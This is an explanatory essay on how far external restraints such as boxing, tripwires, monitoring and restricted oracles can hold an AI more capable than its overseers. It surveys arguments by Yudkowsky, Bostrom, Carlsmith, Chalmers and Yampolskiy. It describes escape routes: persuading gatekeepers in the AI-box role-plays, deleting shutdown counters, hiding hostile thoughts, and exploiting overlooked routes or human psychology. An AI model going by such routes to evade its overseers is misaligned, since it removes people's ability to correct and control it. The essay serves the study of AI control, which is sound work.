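# How large a capability gap between an AI system and its overseers external restraints can survive

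## What both sides agree on and where they part

People can try to keep a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system from doing harm by giving it goals that lead it to behave well, or by limiting what it can do, whatever its goals are. Most researchers would use both approaches, but they disagree about how much anyone can rely on the limits once the system is more capable than the people in charge of it. The answer affects whether anyone should build and use such a system before they know how to set its goals.

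A restraint is anything outside a system's goals that limits what it can do, such as cutting it off from the internet, monitoring its outputs, restricting its access to files or money, or keeping a switch that shuts it down. The overseer is whoever or whatever watches the system, checks its work and can stop it. That could be one person, but more often it is people with software tools, other AI systems, or a mixture of these.

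The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), named the two approaches "motivation selection" and "capability control". According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Motivation selection method*, the first influences what an AI wants to do and the second restricts what it can do. Taming animals is an example of the first. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), from Philosophical Disquisitions, describes how people tamed dogs and cats over many generations until the animals lacked the drive to harm their owners. A tame dog is therefore safe even with the door open. A prison is an example of the second, since it doesn't rely on the inmates' good will. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, uses the prison to distinguish two kinds of restraint. The guards provide oversight, because they notice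 bad behaviour and respond to it, while the bars just make some actions impossible.

*Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, lists his main methods of capability control. "Boxing" minimizes contact between the AI and the outside world. "Tripwires" are tests that the developers run without the system's knowledge, and that shut it down if it crosses some boundary. "Stunting" limits the system's abilities or the information it gets, so it weakens the system itself, whereas boxing is meant to contain a system of given strength. Incentive methods leave the system able to misbehave but give it reasons not to. Bostrom still counts them as capability control because they don't change the system's goals.

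In practice the two approaches mix. Bostrom's "oracle", a machine that only answers questions, would be kept in a box and also have goals that make it content to stay there. Carlsmith advises pursuing both approaches as far as they will go. So the dispute is about which of them people can rely on, and for how long. The goals-not-restraints doctrine is the view that lasting safety must come from what an AI wants and cannot rest on external limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky was the first to argue for it at length, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001).

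### The shared claim

The capability gap is how much more capable an AI system is than its overseers, either overall or at one kind of task. Stuart Armstrong described an early version of the idea in *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* (2013). He reasoned that intelligence implies the ability to achieve goals, so a superintelligence (a system vastly better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) should be much better than humans at achieving its goals. He called the result a "risky power differential". If one of the system's goals is to get past its restraints, its overseers face a more capable opponent.

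Because the gap is relative, it can shrink without any change to the AI. Overseers who get better tools have narrowed it.

Both sides agree that a given restraint becomes less likely to hold as the capability gap widens. The chance that it holds falls from close to 1 when the gap is small to close to 0 when the gap is vast.

*P(g)* is the chance that the restraint holds, for as long as the overseers need it, against a system that is trying to defeat it. A system that doesn't want to leave would stay even without a restraint, so its staying is no evidence that the restraint works. A restraint that lasts a week is no use for a project that takes a year. The claim also compares the same restraint at different gaps, so if overseers add a second restraint, the combination has a different curve.

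Each camp concedes the part of this claim that least supports its own position. Yudkowsky, in the 2001 text, allowed that solutions which depend on an AI's limited intelligence "might function very well in the short term", although he expected them to fail utterly in the long term. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) reports a similar concession from Bostrom, who thought that limits could help in the early stages of development but that nobody could keep a superintelligent "genie" in its bottle. Carlsmith is much more hopeful about restraints, but he writes that people should view any plan which depends on restricting a full superintelligence with "a lot of skepticism", unless trusted, better-than-human AI systems can help restrict it.

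There is also some agreement about timing. IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, published a summary of Bostrom's argument. According to the summary, whether developers use restraints or shape the system's goals, they would have to do so before it becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain.

Both sides can agree that *P(g)* starts near 1 and ends near 0 and still disagree about where it drops and how steeply. The drop could come at a gap no larger than the one between an average engineer and a very good one, or at a gap wider than any between two humans.

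It is easy to forget that the answer depends on the size of the gap, because the most vivid examples involve very small or very large gaps. Showing that no box could hold a superintelligence doesn't refute a plan to box a system slightly more capable than its overseers. Similarly, monitors that reliably catch a weak system misbehaving may or may not catch a much stronger one.

### Two thresholds and the range between them

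The failure threshold is the capability gap above which overseers can no longer rely on restraints. Where it falls on the curve depends on how reliable a restraint needs to be, which depends on the harm a breach could do. A restraint that holds nine times in ten may be good enough if a breach would lose a company a day's work, but it is far too unreliable if a breach could be irreversible and affect everyone. Two people could therefore draw the same curve and still put the failure threshold at different gaps because one requires more certainty. This probably explains some of the disagreement about restraints, but it is hard to say how much because hardly anyone in the debate states how reliable they think restraints need to be.

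A second threshold, the usefulness threshold, is the level of capability at which a restrained system can do work that materially improves the situation, such as research on how to make later systems safe. This threshold matters because restraints may only buy time. *Superintelligence 13* points out that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem mostly to stall a dangerous system. While a careful developer keeps it locked up, a less careful one may build an unrestrained system that overtakes it. On that view, restraints work much like a slowdown in AI research, helpful in the short term while people look for something better. The same summary suggests that a controlled AI might help its developers reach a more stable situation, but it would have to be capable enough to do so.

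Bostrom ran into this problem with stunting. He thought it hard to find a level at which the AI is still useful but cannot escape its developers' control by improving itself. The usable range generalizes this idea. It consists of the capability levels, if there are any, above the usefulness threshold and below the failure threshold.

The failure threshold is a gap and the other threshold is a level, so comparing them requires adding the overseers' own level to the failure threshold. Suppose capability could be measured on a scale, with the overseers at 100. (No such scale exists, and all the numbers here are invented.) A pessimist and an optimist both want restraints that hold with at least 95% probability. Both think a restraint is very safe at a gap of 5 and hopeless at a gap of 500. The pessimist believes the probability drops below 95% at a gap of 10, and the optimist believes it drops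 below 95% at a gap of 40. So the pessimist would trust restraints on systems up to level 110, and the optimist would trust them up to level 140.

Suppose that useful safety research takes a system at level 125 or higher. For the pessimist, no system is usable, because any system strong enough to help is at least 15 points beyond what the restraints can hold. For the optimist, systems from 125 to 140 are usable. Restraints help only if *H + F* is greater than *U*, where *H* is the overseers' level, *F* is the failure threshold and *U* is the usefulness threshold.

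The pessimist's conclusion also depends on how capable an AI system must be to do useful work and how capable its overseers are. If useful work needs only level 105, there is a narrow usable range between 105 and 110, even on the pessimist's curve. If better tools raise the overseers from 100 to 120 and the tolerable gap stays at 10, the pessimist can trust restraints up to 130, which is above the original requirement of 125. People who propose using weaker, trusted AI systems to help watch stronger ones are hoping for roughly this second outcome.

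### Whether the range exists

Carlsmith calls the usable range a "sweet spot" and thinks restraints may be able to keep roughly human-level systems inside it. Human-level here means about as capable as skilled people across most intellectual tasks. Joe Rogero (2025), in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, doubts that this range exists. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people intend, and Rogero argues that a system able to solve it could also work out that its own goals don't match. He gave a 2% chance that AI companies will find and maintain a level of capability at which a system can solve alignment but will fail to notice and act on its own misalignment.

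The 2% figure is lower than it would need to be if the question were only about restraints, so it should not be read as an estimate of how often restraints would fail. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use AI systems safely without trusting them, replied that he normally pictures systems that may well know they are misaligned, and overseers who get useful work out of them anyway. His range extends to the point where the restraints stop holding, which could be well above the point where a system notices and acts on its misalignment, where Rogero's range ends. Rogero answered that he also suspects any AI smart enough to solve alignment is smart enough to escape control, but he left the argument for later.

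Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, questioned the other end of the range, the point at which systems become useful enough. He claimed that people might get "a bunch of pretty helpful labor" out of systems too weak to rebel while keeping them under control, not that such systems could take over safety research completely. The disagreement seems to depend on what counts as useful. If it means solving alignment outright, the threshold is very high and Rogero's doubts are hard to answer. If it means speeding up human researchers by a worthwhile amount, the threshold is lower and the range is more likely to exist.

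Even if such a range exists, it may be hard to stay in. Rogero expects that leading companies would go straight past it to build more capable systems. *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the successor to the institute that published Yudkowsky's 2001 text, argues that AI is unlikely to remain for long at about the level of the best human scientists. Developers can add computing power to an AI far more easily than evolution could enlarge the human brain. MIRI also expects weak AI systems to combine subhuman and superhuman skills. A single number for capability could therefore be misleading, since a system could be mediocre overall but far ahead of its overseers at the one skill needed to defeat a particular restraint.

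### Four positions

A few writers take neither side, because they doubt that a vast gap would matter in the way the others suppose. *Superintelligence 13* collects several of their remarks. The science writer Brian Clegg, reviewing Bostrom's book, thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to basic ways of cutting an AI's power, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called the matter an engineering problem and expected people to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. The economist Robin Hanson argued that AIs living under the same institutions as everyone else will keep the peace for the same reasons neighbours do, and that this matters more than whether they have the right values. Their reasons have little in common, and none of these remarks specifies how large a gap would make restraints fail.

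The positions also differ in the kind of support behind them. Nearly all of it is argument, though Yudkowsky has added thought experiments, some written as fiction, such as his story *That Alien Message*. Measurements come mainly from those who think restraints can hold a useful system, because their claim is about systems near enough to the present to test. Carlsmith wants red teams, people or AI systems who play the attacker, to try to defeat the restraints before anyone depends on them. He grants that a red team as capable as the system might still miss a way out that the system would find.

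| Position | Main holders | Failure threshold | Usefulness threshold | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraints fail near human level | Yudkowsky, Rogero | At or just above human level | At or above the point of failure | Argument, thought experiment |
| Restraints buy time | Bostrom | Below superintelligence, no level given | No level given | Argument |
| Restraints can hold a useful system | Carlsmith, Shlegeris, Greenblatt | Somewhat above human level | Around human level, lower for partial help | Argument, some measurement |
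| The vast gap may never matter | Clegg, Kelly, Hanson | None given | None given | Argument |

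## The view that restraints fail at or just above human level

Yudkowsky holds the most pessimistic of these positions. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* is a design manual for what he called a Friendly AI, one that would want to help people. In it he mostly treated restraints as something the builders shouldn't rely on, and he never named a gap at which they fail. But he described which safeguards he would put on a weak system and why he would stop trusting them on a stronger one, so readers can infer roughly where he thought restraints would fail.

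### Designing for the worst case

Yudkowsky conceded that restraints might work in the short term, but he said designers should assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI. He called this assumption "conservative" in the engineer's sense of the word. An engineer designing a toll bridge is conservative if he assumes ten times the expected number of drivers, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks, whereas an accountant planning the same bridge would assume only half the expected number.

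Yudkowsky wanted designers to assume that their AI might become superintelligent within weeks or hours, that it might have its own technology and no longer need people, and that they might not get a second try. He also wanted them to assume that an AI which tried to hide hostile thoughts from its programmers would probably succeed. A cautious forecaster might instead assume that an AI will need months or years to get past human level, that it will have to cooperate with people to survive, and that someone can shut it down if the first version goes wrong.

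Someone could accept Yudkowsky's whole list as a design standard and still believe that restraints would hold most systems, just as the engineer doesn't expect all the trucks the design allows for. The size of the possible loss justifies the standard. Yudkowsky compared an AI that runs a city's traffic, and could affect a few million lives, with one that could affect billions of people and humanity's whole future. He wrote that, on a strict count, a 0.1% chance of the powerful AI should weigh as much in people's planning as a 100% chance of the traffic system. He didn't fully endorse that way of counting, but he thought it led in the right direction. Anyone who reasons like this will put the failure threshold at a smaller gap, even if they believe nothing unusual about how restraints perform.

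But Yudkowsky also had the unusual belief that a very powerful AI arising from very rapid self-improvement was the most likely outcome. He wrote that he pictured it for this reason, and not only because it was prudent to plan for. Good evidence that restraints hold 95% of the time at some gap would count against his forecast for that gap, but not against his design standard, since he could reply that 95% is far too low.

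### Safeguards for a weaker system

Yudkowsky did want restraints on AI systems that were still far below human level. His example of a missed opportunity was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could improve its own problem-solving rules. Yudkowsky thought Lenat took a tiny but real risk when he first switched it on, because nothing would have stopped the program if it had been able to improve itself without limit.

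Yudkowsky proposed adding a counter to any self-improving program. If a program that normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself in a day makes 50,000 within 24 hours, the counter alerts the programmers, saves the program's state and shuts it down. The counter has to check after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve a lot in an hour. For somewhat more advanced systems, he suggested three limits. The AI would have its own goals of pausing self-improvement at 50,000 and shutting down at 51,000, and a piece of ordinary code would force a shutdown at 51,050 if it did neither. In Bostrom's terms, the counter is a tripwire. Yudkowsky called it "makeshift", but he thought every self-improving system should have one.

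He expected the safeguard to stop working once the system could notice it. A program that understood its own code might wonder why it had been off for eight hours. It might even delete the counter, mistaking it for a bug. Beyond that point, he wrote, safeguards must be "cooperative", meaning that the AI needs a reason within its own goals to keep them. Such a safeguard is no longer a restraint, because it depends on the AI's willingness to keep it.

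This line has no fixed relation to human level, because it depends on how well a system understands its own code. A system that is worse than people at most things could still read its source code and find the counter, so the restraint could fail against a system less capable than its overseers. The same counter might survive a much larger gap if it were on a separate machine and the system had no way to edit it. The example is therefore better evidence about one weak point of one restraint than about restraints in general.

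Yudkowsky came closer to naming a safe range when he discussed cooperation. He wrote that any intelligent AI has a reason to get along with people who have something it wants or who could hurt it, whether its goal is to help, to build a 200-foot cheesecake or even, ultimately, to exterminate humanity. He expected this incentive to last as long as AI systems stayed in "the close vicinity of human intelligence", took part in human commerce and lacked the physical means to try to wipe people out. After that, an AI would keep cooperating only if its programmers had given it goals that made it do so.

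So Yudkowsky accepted that a near-human AI with terrible goals might behave well for selfish reasons. Hanson's argument that AIs will keep the peace for the same reasons neighbours do relies on the same incentive. They disagree about whether the rough equality behind that incentive will last. Yudkowsky's condition also has two parts, and one could hold without the other. A system could be well above human level and still lack the physical means to do large-scale harm, and many restraints are meant to keep it that way.

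### Why he thought the contest was already lost

Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to plan on winning a contest with a more capable AI. He said people imagined "safeguards on safeguards" against things an AI could do only long after it had begun to go wrong, and concluded, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

Yudkowsky based this claim on an argument about self-modification. In his view, an AI that can rewrite any part of itself will sooner or later remove whatever conflicts with its goals, so the only features that last are those it would restore if someone deleted them. His example was Gandhi, who was free to become evil but never did, because his own values gave him no reason to. Yudkowsky still wanted safeguards on a Friendly AI, since stray radiation can corrupt a computer's memory and programmers make mistakes, and he expected the AI itself to see the need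 and help build them. He expected those safeguards to catch accidents in an AI that shared its builders' goals, but not to restrain one that didn't.

The argument is weaker against restraints outside the AI, because the AI can't remove them by thinking differently. For these, Yudkowsky relied on a separate judgement that an unfriendly AI above human level "probably counts as a total loss for humanity" even if its builders have locked it in a basement with no internet access and only a text terminal. For an AI loose on the internet, he replaced "probably" with "definitely". He gave little support in that passage for his claim about the confined AI, and "probably" leaves room for some boxes to hold.

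His view therefore depends heavily on what he meant by "above human level". He thought the step from human to slightly more than human was as large as the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. He also thought people overrate the differences among themselves. An ordinary person and Einstein have the same anatomy and about the same number of neurons, while nobody has ever replaced one human worker with ten chimpanzees.

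If he was right, a system "just above human level" is already far above its overseers, and people can infer almost nothing about that distance from the gap between an average engineer and a very good one. This may be the most important premise in his case, and he supported it only by analogy. The analogy also involves gradual change, since a great many generations lived between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, and each was hardly cleverer than its parents. Whether AI development will also pass through small steps, and how long each will last, is a question about the speed of takeoff.

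### The fast prisoner

The best-known thought experiments about boxing are more vivid than anything in the 2001 text, but they assume very different capability gaps. The oldest, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, is in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay about the arrival of minds greater than ours. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine such machines, physically or with built-in rules, and still examine and use their results safely. Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical".

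Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only a limited data connection to masters outside who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. He had little doubt that, over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

At that ratio, a year inside the house lasts about half a minute outside. If the masters take a week to study one piece of advice, the prisoner has roughly 19,000 years to plan the next. Vinge expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but the mind would still experience those weeks as tens of thousands of years.

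The prisoner in Vinge's argument thinks faster than the masters but is no cleverer. Vinge called this advantage "weak superhumanity" and distinguished it from "strong superhumanity", a difference in the quality of thought that he found hard to describe. He doubted that a thousand years of thinking like a dog would add up to any human insight. His argument is stronger because it doesn't require genius and shows how an ordinary mind might escape through patience alone.

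It is much less clear what would happen with a prisoner who thinks only twice as fast as its masters. If they spend a week on a piece of advice, the prisoner has the equivalent of two weeks to think. Two full-time reviewers could match that, whereas at Vinge's ratio it would take a million. Matching the prisoner's hours may not be enough, since even a hundred reviewers may all miss the same trick. But Vinge's argument depends on the prisoner's advantage in time, and he doesn't indicate in the essay where between a ratio of two and a ratio of a million that advantage becomes overwhelming.

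### The simulated civilisation

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, published on 22 May 2008, is told from the prisoners' point of view. In its world, the average IQ is 140 on our scale, and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand instead of one in a million. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, and the changes turn out to be a message from the beings who run the simulation these people live in. The captives outsmart their creators and escape. Arthur Frost later adapted the story as a video, *That Alien Message the Animation*, which ends the same way.

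The capability gap in the story is enormous. With seven billion people, that world would have seven million potential Einsteins, compared with seven thousand in ours. They all work on the same problem and have far more time to think than their creators. A single system slightly better than its overseers has none of these advantages.

The story also makes a point about evidence that bears more directly on small gaps. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a later forum post, summarizes Yudkowsky's view that Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists but still very inefficiently in absolute terms. A huge team studying an alien transmission bit by bit could work out something like Galileo's account of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture.

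If that is right, people should be careful about restraints that withhold information from an AI, which is part of what Bostrom calls stunting. Overseers decide what is safe to reveal by asking what they themselves could infer from it. A more capable system could infer more, so the restraint is weaker than it looks to its designers. This seems true at any gap, because even a slightly more capable system will infer slightly more from the same information, and the overseers won't know exactly how much more. But the story doesn't show whether a slight advantage in inference makes the restraint slightly weaker or useless. The creators in the story were also careless, because they sent their captives a message that revealed there was an outside to escape to.

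### The AI-box role-plays

People used to tell Yudkowsky that they would just keep an AI isolated in a computer, and that nothing it could say would make them release it. He offered to play the AI, in what became the AI-box experiment. The forum LessWrong describes the rules. Two people talk over text chat, one playing an AI in a box and the other a gatekeeper who can let it out. The AI player wins by persuading the gatekeeper to release it, and the gatekeeper wins by refusing until time runs out. In Yudkowsky's games, the gatekeeper had to keep listening for at least two hours.

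Yudkowsky won the first two games. In one, he had promised the gatekeeper $10 for keeping the AI in. The other was a $20 bet with someone who couldn't imagine anything that even a superhuman AI could say to get out. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

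Justin Corwin, also playing the AI, ran a longer series of 26 trials. LessWrong's *AI boxing*, an older version of the same entry, reports that gatekeepers let both men out on many occasions but not all. It gives no count for Corwin, and "many" could mean ten of his 26 trials or nearly all, so his series is less informative than its size suggests.

All the players were human, so the games involved no capability gap beyond whatever advantage one person has over another in an argument. Yudkowsky inferred that if a human can talk his way out, a superintelligence certainly could, which is reasonable but again concerns a very large gap. The result is more surprising for small gaps, where both sides agree that a restraint is very likely to hold, because the lone gatekeeper held in only two of Yudkowsky's five games. Five games are too few to fix the rate. The 95% confidence interval for how often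 a gatekeeper holds runs from about 5% to about 85%, and even 85% would be poor for a restraint protecting anything important.

Taken at face value, the role-plays suggest that this restraint fails below human level, and a slight capability gap would make failure more likely. But the restraint is unusually weak, because a single person can open the box without asking anyone and has to keep talking to the AI for two hours. Overseers could require three people to agree, or give the power of release to someone who never speaks to the AI. Nobody tested either arrangement in these games. The results are a good reason never to rely on one person's resolve, but they don't show how well a sensibly designed restraint would do against an opponent slightly better than Yudkowsky.

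### Objections to the role-plays

Critics have doubted whether the games show even that much, partly because the players selected themselves. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached him, so they may have been unusually interested in the idea or unusually open to his way of arguing. Corwin's trials partly answer this objection. He approached his own subjects and set no time limit, and they still let him out many times, though he may have picked people he thought he could persuade. The $20 player is better evidence against the suspicion that only believers gave in, because he started out certain that he wouldn't.

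The small stakes are a more serious problem. A gatekeeper who lost one of the early games lost $10 or $20, and no real AI got loose. Someone who believed that opening the box might kill everyone would have a far stronger reason to keep refusing. Yudkowsky's later games only partly answer this objection, because he won one of the three that had thousands of dollars at stake, after winning both of his low-stakes games. The critics would predict that pattern, but chance would also produce it fairly often. If three wins fall at random among five games, both low-stakes games will be wins three times in ten. The players also changed along with the stakes. Yudkowsky thought the later players were mostly curious and didn't sincerely believe that a superhuman AI would fail to persuade them.

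The stakes were also unrealistic for the AI player, who had nothing real to offer the gatekeeper, while an actual system might have a great deal. So it is hard to say which side the artificial setting favoured overall.

Yudkowsky also made it a condition that neither player would reveal what was said, and he has never published the logs of his five games. His reason was that readers who saw the argument that worked on someone else would say they would have handled it differently. He has disclosed only that he used no clever trick and did it "the hard way". Outsiders therefore can't check whether the gatekeepers gave in for reasons that would also move a real overseer, or for reasons that only make sense in a game, such as boredom or politeness. The format doesn't require secrecy, since LessWrong lists a published log of a game between two other players, MileyCyrus and Dorikka.

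Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that he set out to refute a specific boast, made by people who said no words could ever persuade them. Persuading such a person once proves them wrong, whatever the words were. That reply is fair, but unpublished games can't show much more. Estimating how often a careful overseer would give in would require the logs and many more trials.

### Strategies that overseers can't foresee

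The prisoner and the simulated civilisation assume huge gaps and the role-plays assume none, so showing that restraints fail at a slight gap takes a further argument. The best candidate is what Yudkowsky and others call cognitive uncontainability. An agent is cognitively uncontainable for a given observer if the observer can't work out in advance everything it might do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on a site of explanatory articles, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you could predict exactly how Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as it does by making those moves yourself. Anyone it can beat therefore can't fully predict it.

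The idea supports the pessimists' case because it doesn't require a large capability gap. Arbital adds that an AI could be less competent than a human overall and still surprise people if it searched options that humans find hard to explore. Similarly, the gatekeepers in the role-plays couldn't think of anything that would persuade them, and Yudkowsky took this to mean only that their search had found nothing. An overseer who designs a restraint is running the same kind of search and has to find every way out, because the system needs only one that the overseer missed.

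Small risks add up when there are many ways past a restraint. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 50 such routes, and each has a 1% chance of being one that the overseers have overlooked and the system will find. If these chances are independent, the restraint holds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If the overseers cut the number of routes to 5, it holds about 95% of the time against the same system. Pessimists believe that the real world always contains far more routes than anyone has listed, while people who favour restraints believe that isolation can remove most of them.

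Arbital gives noughts and crosses as an example of a case where the routes really are few. Even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy, because the game is small enough for a human to master. The entry also warns that every game runs on a computer, which is part of a much more complicated world. A machine that could use its own circuits as a radio transmitter would have options outside the game.

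An agent is strongly cognitively uncontainable if it knows facts that its observers don't, and can use them to form plans that the observers wouldn't recognise as good even if they saw them in advance. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a proposal to bring in cold water from the river and run it over nearby surfaces. But if they saw only a sketch of an air conditioner, with no demonstration or explanation, they would have no reason to think that it would cool anything. In a LessWrong version set in the tenth century, the observers would first have to learn how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

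This is a serious difficulty for any plan in which people review an AI's proposals before acting on them. Reviewers can reject a proposal that looks dangerous, but in the strong case the dangerous proposal looks harmless or pointless. The example doesn't involve any difference in brainpower. The argument on LessWrong is that the tenth century couldn't have contained the twentieth even though everyone concerned was a biological human, and that there is little reason to think ours is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

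The difference in the example, though, is about a thousand years of accumulated science. A system slightly more capable than its overseers would start with roughly their knowledge, and would have to discover something important that they had missed and keep it secret until it was useful. Vinge's prisoner has thousands of years between reviews to do this, but a system that thinks at about the speed of its overseers would have only as long as they leave it unwatched. It might still happen, perhaps most easily where human knowledge is patchy. LessWrong singles out human psychology, which is complicated and poorly understood, and where the tricks people have already found were often surprising.

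The same entry lists reasons to doubt strong uncontainability. We seem to understand some subjects well enough to rule out surprises. Chemists, for example, have good reason to believe that no agent, however clever, can turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations, also provides some weak evidence. If physics allowed much more powerful technology than we know of, such as faster-than-light travel, their absence would be even harder to explain.

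Neither reason bears much on a boxed AI with a person overseeing it. The LessWrong entry therefore asks whether overseers could restrict an AI's inputs and outputs so tightly that it can't exploit human psychology and has no other interesting options. Whether such an AI would be useful is a separate question. The entry also asks how confident anyone could reasonably be, under the best conditions, that such a box had contained an AI, and whether the answer is closer to 20% or 80%. Even 80% would be too low for someone who needs the box to hold 95% of the time. The entry leaves the question open and doesn't specify how capable the AI is.

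## The view that restraints buy time but have no stated safe level

Several philosophers and computer scientists who wrote about confinement between 2010 and 2016 were more hopeful about it than Yudkowsky. They expected a good box to hold an early system for a while, giving people time to look for a way to get its goals right, though they thought no box would hold a superintelligence. They rarely said how capable a system would have to be before confinement stopped working, and the few levels they mentioned are very far apart.

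### Chalmers's three levels

The philosopher David Chalmers came closest to naming a threshold. The blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009) reports a talk in which he proposed creating AI inside simulated worlds. He used "singularity" to mean a rapid rise to superintelligence, as each generation of systems designs a more capable one. A singularity would be leakproof if nothing could get out of the simulation. According to the post, Chalmers argued that creating AI this way was safest because people could control the effects.

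By 2010 Chalmers had decided that a truly leakproof singularity was impossible, or at least pointless, because people have to observe a simulated world to benefit from it, and whatever they observe affects them. He still thought confinement might work for a time, depending on the system's level of intelligence. He defined "AI" as at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He thought AI++ would almost certainly escape if it wanted to. He was more hopeful about AI and AI+, and thought it reasonable to expect an initial period in which people could observe such systems without giving them control over the world.

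So his failure threshold lies somewhere between a system slightly smarter than the smartest person and one that sees us roughly as we see mice. That range is wide enough that both Carlsmith and a fairly pessimistic reader of Yudkowsky could put their own thresholds inside it.

The gap that restraints can survive also depends on whether the system can talk to people. Chalmers thought that if even an AI+ knew about people and could communicate with them, it could presumably persuade them to release it, for example by describing the diseases it would cure. He placed his hopes in systems that have no contact with people and know little about them. He based this on reasoning about persuasion and cited Yudkowsky's role-plays.

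In a footnote, Chalmers suggested another marker, the point at which the systems start to design others as intelligent as themselves. People might then have to decide whether to leave the systems in isolation. This could happen soon after human level, since the people who built the first human-level AI would have just designed something as intelligent as themselves. But they would have done so as a large community, so a single system as intelligent as one person might still be far from being able to do it.

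He also noticed that confinement can keep the gap from growing. A system in a simulated world can't run faster than the underlying computer allows, and its overseers can slow that computer down. This partly answers Vinge's thought experiment about the fast prisoner, because the overseers can remove the system's speed advantage, although they would also get less work out of it.

### Oracles cleverer than their programmers

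Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom analyzed question-answering systems at length in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). The shorter *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* covers the same material. It names no safe level of capability, but it rejects the idea that a superintelligent AI is safe merely because it is in a box.

Some of the reasons apply at much lower levels of capability. A system comparable to one human could run faster as hardware improved. Its owners could train it once in each skill, copy it as many times as they liked, and network the copies into a committee that no human group could out-think. If so, overseers could face a large gap almost as soon as AI matches an individual person. This argument is stronger than an analogy with earlier species because people already copy programs and speed them up.

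The paper also advises developers to always assume that a useful oracle is considerably more intelligent than its programmers. On that assumption, any useful oracle would be smarter than its overseers, so a restraint that works only against equals would not help.

Some restraints depend on the gap much more than others. A "honey pot" is something tempting that the overseers forbid the system to touch, to see whether it will obey. It is a good test early in development but nearly useless against a superintelligence. The paper compares it to the apple in Eden, which was a worthwhile test only while Adam and Eve were less clever than God. Crude physical barriers should last longer as the gap grows. An oracle might hack an advanced electronic lock using a blinking light, but without limbs it can't break down a wall, so a well-designed physical box would leave persuasion as the way out.

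Another check should work at almost any gap. The overseers ask only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and exhaustively check a random selection of the answers. If they check 1,000 and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of all the answers are bad. The oracle's cleverness doesn't matter, as long as it can't tell which answers they will check. But 0.3% of 10,000 answers is 30, and one bad answer might be enough to cause a disaster. The method also limits the oracle to saving people time, because it can't tell them anything they could never have found out themselves.

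### Boxes for systems of unknown ability

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to make Chalmers's idea more rigorous. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a protocol that might delay harm while humanity benefited from a superintelligence, the kind of system Chalmers expected to escape. Yampolskiy did not tie this delay to a level of capability.

His protocol also limits people to questions that have two equally likely answers and that they could work out on their own. It is hard to think of an important question that would qualify, and a system might gradually get people to relax the rules.

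In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy called long-term, secure confinement unlikely, but said people should never release the AI, even if they had reason to think it was benign. Wanting permanent confinement while doubting it is possible makes sense only if people use the delay to find another solution. In *The Singularity*, a reply to his commentators, Chalmers wasn't sure he agreed about never releasing the AI. He thought someone would probably build an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. Yampolskiy has since become more pessimistic about control in general, and has argued that people cannot fully control advanced AI (Yampolskiy 2022).

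*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy, is about how to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. It starts from the problem that developers have to build the container before they know how capable the system is, because they run tests partly to find that out. The paper refers to a level of intelligence past which it is unsafe for people to converse with the system, and another past which even reading its logs is unsafe, but gives no value for either.

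Developers can't choose precautions to suit a system's capability level until they have measured it, and measuring it may already be dangerous. The problem is less serious if each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, because developers could use results from one to estimate what to expect from the next.

### Why Bostrom thought restraints were temporary

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives no safe level either, although one of his proposals, ability tripwires, requires one. These are regular tests that shut a system down if it gets close to a capability threshold, which someone has to choose. According to IEET, Bostrom thought tripwires could be useful, particularly during development and alongside other methods, but warned that an advanced AI might get round them in some unexpected way and that developers might lose patience if the tests kept interrupting their work.

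Bostrom came closer to giving numbers when he discussed incentives. He imagined an AI whose only goal is to receive secret codes, which its developers hand out one at a time. The first code provides 99% of the maximum utility (the quantity the AI tries to maximize), the second provides 99% of what remains, and so on. He claimed that the AI will always cooperate if it believes that defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next code and that cooperating carries a risk below 1%.

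These numbers are only just enough to guarantee that the AI does better by cooperating. If losing a code means getting nothing, cooperating is worth at least 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801 of the maximum, from the first code alone. Defecting is worth at most 0.98, even if the AI gets everything it wants whenever it succeeds. But if the risk from defecting were 1.9% rather than 2%, defecting could be worth up to 0.981, and the AI might prefer it.

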